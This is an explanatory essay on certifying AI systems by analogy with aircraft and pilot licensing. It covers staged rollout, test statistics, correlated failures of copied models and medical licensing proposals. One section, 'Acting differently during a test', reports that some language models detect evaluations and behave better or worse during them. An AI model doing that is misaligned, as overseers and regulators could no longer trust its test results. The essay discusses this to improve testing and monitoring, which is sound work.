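Test crews first taxi a new aircraft slowly, then fast. Its first flight is often just a take-off, a circuit of the airfield and a landing. The crews then try more demanding conditions a little at a time, until they have shown that the aircraft is safe at the limits of its design. The results determine what ordinary pilots may do with it. The developer of a coding agent could similarly let it first suggest changes, then make changes that a programmer can easily undo, and only later work on software that customers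 depend on.

Small steps work well for aircraft because a slightly higher speed usually changes the handling only slightly, so the crew gets some warning of trouble. O'Connor acknowledges that an AI system's limits are more complicated, that they may shift as it learns, and that the same input can produce different outputs. It is also hard to know which steps are small for an AI system. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, making one folder read-only could break an agent's solution.

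Even so, working in stages limits the harm from a bad surprise, and each stage provides evidence from real work. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* takes a similar approach. The agency wants to gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft and small drones before accepting it for critical functions in airliners.

### Is good behaviour enough?

Roboff's argument assumes that regulators can judge a system by what it does, without understanding how it works. Some engineers in the industry agree. Ford, a panellist in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, says that engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, and that pilots don't care whether the feature is a neural network or ordinary software.

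Inspection can find faults that tests miss. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not include a faulty sensor, yet anyone who read the design could see that the software relied on one sensor at a time. A reviewer can't easily find such a weakness in a neural network's weights. Engineers normally have to list the ways a system could fail before it is certified, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify these for a learned system.

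The best reply is that regulators don't license pilots on behaviour alone either, but also require training and experience. EASA (2026) asks for comparable evidence about AI, including how developers chose and labelled the training data, because a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". Engineers can also surround a network with conventional software that blocks dangerous outputs. This works best when those outputs are easy to define. A limiter can stop a network from banking an aircraft past 30 degrees, but one that stops an office agent from giving bad advice is much harder to write.

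The FAA doesn't reject learned software. It notes that the newest collision-avoidance standard uses risk models developed through machine learning, and it suggests extensive stress testing where requirements can't be traced in the usual way. It disagrees with the licensing argument mainly about treating such software as if it were a person.

### Why a short check works for people

In *To Certify or Qualify AI* (2025), army helicopter pilot Krueger and colleagues Wortham and Szajnfarber compare how aircraft and pilots are approved. They write that an aircraft must be tested in every environment where it may operate. A pilot could face an infinite number of situations, so the examiner tests the pilot's judgement in a few of them.

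Those few situations would prove very little on their own. If a pilot handles 12 emergencies correctly and the examiner knows nothing else, the pilot could still mishandle about 22 per cent of such emergencies (calculated later). Examiners accept so small a sample because they know a great deal about people. They don't check, for example, whether a pilot knows that a cow on the runway is a solid obstacle. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that human licensing assumes abilities that nobody tests, such as maturity and life experience.

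An AI system may pass the same test without having those abilities. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) makes this point about professional exams, which language models have passed with scores far above the human average. People take a medical exam after years of training, so a pass is evidence of much more than the ability to answer the questions. The models in the simulated cockpit emergencies often skipped steps they had carried out in other runs, so one successful run could have misled an examiner.

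Supporters can reply that the test for an AI system doesn't have to be short. ILS Stuttgart's *Trusting AI Pilots?* describes an "AI flight school" built on a commercial flight simulator. An electronic instructor demonstrates manoeuvres and emergencies for the AI system to imitate, and an electronic examiner scores its safety, stability and accuracy as it flies. The researchers automated both roles because they expected AI systems to need far more practice than people. They propose this training in addition to the usual checks on software.

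Henry Liu and Greg McGuire of the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre propose a two-part driving test for autonomous vehicles in *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, an article in The Hill. One part has about 50 tests of ordinary driving competence. The other tests the software in a varied set of the most dangerous situations. Mcity developed the method and so has a stake in its adoption, but the competence test has already exposed faults in commercial systems that their developers then had to correct.

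A longer test helps only if it includes the situations in which the system fails, and examiners who plan for human mistakes may leave out situations that only a machine would get wrong. According to an opinion article in CTech, autonomous vehicles still fail in ways no human would, even though the robotaxi company Waymo reports 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over 220 million miles. A system that fails in unusual ways can still be safer on average, but examiners will find it harder to predict where it will fail.

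Testers can draw situations at random from real work instead of guessing which ones to test. The case for trusting the system then depends on how many tests it has passed, because the examiner can't rely on a shared human background as they could with a pilot.

### Is it still the system that passed?

Pilots change between checks as they forget, fall ill or pick up bad habits. Krueger and colleagues note that nobody can measure objectively whether a pilot has changed, so pilots retake their tests every year. A neural network with fixed weights is easier to check for changes, because an operator can confirm that every weight is the same as on the day of the test.

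The FAA uses "learned AI" for a system that stays fixed in service and "learning AI" for one that keeps changing. Regulators can assess each version of learned AI before its release. They can't do this for learning AI, so they would need a way to assess the learning process itself, which the FAA still treats as a research problem.

But an AI agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, because it also depends on the agent's instructions, tools and stored notes, and on the websites and software it uses. Differences in software, for example, caused most of the worst error in OpenAI's replay tests. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) asks how someone dealing with an agent could confirm that a certificate belongs to that agent, and when an authority should revoke it.

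One answer is to license the whole configuration, including the tools, and test it again after every change. This is manageable for a cockpit system that changes once a year. But if a developer changes an agent every week, a test of 10,000 runs may take too long to repeat. The developer can then rely on the old results only by showing that they still hold after the change. A pilot who gets a new navigation display needs some extra training, but an examiner can assume that the pilot still knows how to land.

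### Acting differently during a test

Pilots do better in rehearsed checks than in surprise emergencies, but they have the same strong reason to fly safely in both. Some language models can detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better or worse than they otherwise would. Flight testing offers no solution to this problem, because a wing's lift doesn't depend on whether anyone is recording it.

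This objection applies to some AI systems much more than others. A network that finds the runway in a camera image cannot detect that it is being tested, and the FAA says aircraft designers are starting with image processing and complex algorithms. Testers of such systems mainly need to ensure that the test images resemble real ones. For an agent built on a language model, testers can use records of real work to make the test harder to recognise, and the operator can keep monitoring the agent in service, so that the licence depends on monitoring as well as the exam.

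### Copies of one model share their faults

An airline's thousand pilots have different weaknesses. If the airline replaced them with copies of one AI system, a situation that made one copy fail might make them all fail. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) observes that the variety among human operators gives some protection against a failure across a whole fleet.

Suppose a new kind of sensor fault appears on 1,000 aircraft, and each pilot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mishandling it. If their mistakes are independent, on average one pilot will fail, and the chance of ten or more failures is about one in ten million. Now suppose all the aircraft carry the same AI system, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that makes it mishandle this fault every time. The average is still one failure, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 aircraft fail.

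Shared faults also weaken cross-checking. If one pilot makes a dangerous mistake on 1 flight in 100, and a second pilot independently misses 1 in 100 of those mistakes, a dangerous mistake goes uncorrected on only 1 flight in 10,000. A second copy of the same AI system might miss every mistake the first makes, leaving the rate at 1 in 100.

Copying also has an advantage, because developers can test one AI system in depth and apply the results to every copy. No airline can afford to test each pilot on thousands of emergencies, as *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* acknowledges. When developers find a fault, they can correct it in every copy. They can also use a different model as the second checker, though two models trained on similar data may still share some faults.

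People aren't fully independent of one another either. American Airlines' upset exercise exposed thousands of pilots to the same misleading lesson about the rudder. But those pilots had also learned from other instructors and aircraft, so they wouldn't all have reacted to wake turbulence in the same way.

### What 10,000 clean runs can show

Suppose an AI system completes *n* simulated tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, by the usual 95 per cent standard, is the one that would produce it only 5 per cent of the time:

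(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000. An agent that handles a million tasks a day could fail 300 times a day at that rate. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show it. One failure in the 10,000 runs would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000. (For the 12 emergencies in a pilot's check, the approximation is too rough, and the exact equation gives 22 per cent.)

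Airlines have recently had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, so a system would need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident to show this way that it is as safe. Road testing has the same difficulty. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites a 2016 paper on how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show they are safe. Even if nobody had died in Waymo's 220 million miles, its rate of fatal crashes could still be as high as 1.4 per 100 million miles, compared with roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. Waymo can show a clear improvement in serious crashes because those are more common than fatal ones.

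The rule also requires independent runs. If testers write 100 scenarios and run each one 100 times, they have 10,000 runs but only 100 different situations. For a fault that depends on the situation, such as misunderstanding one type of alarm, *n* is closer to 100 and the limit is about 3 per cent.

### Errors that more runs can't find

The 3/*n* rule puts a limit on the failure rate in the simulator. To see how this can differ from the rate in service, let *q* be the share of real tasks containing something the simulator leaves out. Let *a* be the failure rate on the tasks it reproduces correctly, and *b* the failure rate on the others. Then

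real failure rate = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*

More simulated runs give a better estimate of *a* but no information about *b*. Suppose a simulated office never includes a document with out-of-date instructions, although 1 per cent of real tasks do, and the agent mishandles half of those. Even if it never fails otherwise, its real failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5, or 50 in 10,000. After 10,000 clean runs, the tester would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000. After a million, the tester would lower that limit to 3 in a million, but the real rate would be unchanged.

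Boeing could likewise have repeated its MCAS test a thousand times without learning how pilots would respond to the alerts it left out. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the error affects all of its real work, so *q* is 1.

Real tasks can reveal such an error quickly. In the office example, 600 randomly chosen real tasks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure, which a million simulated runs could never reveal. Someone would have to supervise those tasks closely enough to notice the failure and prevent harm, much as an instructor sits beside a new airline pilot. For failures as rare as one in a million, the supervised period would be impractically long.

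### Medical licensing and the question of responsibility

The most detailed recent proposal for licensing AI comes from medicine. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, point out that US regulators have mostly cleared AI tools for narrow, well-defined tasks, while language models already support diagnosis and treatment more broadly. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* sets out the licensing system they propose, which has close parallels with a pilot's career:

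| Stage | Airline pilot | Proposed system for medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Theory exam and skill test | National exams for each competence |
| Supervised work | First airline flights beside an instructor | A "residency" in selected health systems |
| Permitted work | Named aircraft types | Named functions, patients and degree of autonomy |
| Later checks | Regular simulator checks | Yearly rerun of updated tests, plus results from real patients |
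| Discipline | Loss of the licence | Probation, required corrections or loss of the licence |

This proposal is stronger than a licence based on an exam alone because the supervised stage and the results from real patients could reveal errors in the exam. Yearly tests would be too infrequent for a model that changes every few months, unless each change also triggered a new test. Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter also support licensing, especially for AI that plans and carries out tasks without supervision. An exam is least informative for those systems, although they probably most need some form of control.

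In its roadmap, the FAA tells the aviation industry to treat AI as a computer, "not as a human". The FAA says AI can perform an autopilot's functions but "cannot be a copilot". Personifying the software could make it unclear who is responsible for it, and the FAA wants the designer to remain responsible. Personifying it could also lead pilots to expect human-like mistakes and to think they can reason or negotiate with the system in an emergency.

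Licensing an AI system needn't shift responsibility away from the company. Under the medical proposal, developers would be liable when a system works with more autonomy, while the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for riskier functions. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* describes a 2026 article in favour of leaving the algorithm unlicensed and giving the organisations that build and use it duties such as accuracy testing, human oversight and record-keeping. In practice the two approaches could require much the same tests. But pilots have a reason to be careful because they lose their livelihood if they lose their licence, whereas suspending an AI system puts pressure only on the company behind it.

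The FAA's worry about misunderstanding is harder to answer. The Stuttgart researchers hope that human-style training will increase trust in AI pilots, and ask whether meeting human standards would be enough to win over the public. It might be, because passengers know what a pilot's licence means. But passengers would probably also assume that a licensed AI has the other abilities of a human pilot, which the licence test doesn't cover.

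A narrower certificate would be less likely to mislead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an outside body certify only that an agent acts with no more than a stated degree of independence. The developer would submit the agent with evidence, and the outside body would run private tests that the developer couldn't train the agent on. In the World Economic Forum article *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong separates the ability to make a decision from permission to make it, and asks whether that permission should remain valid when the weather, data quality or the software's behaviour changes. If permission depended on such conditions, an air taxi could be allowed to choose its own route in clear weather but need a person's approval in a thunderstorm, even if it had passed tests in both.
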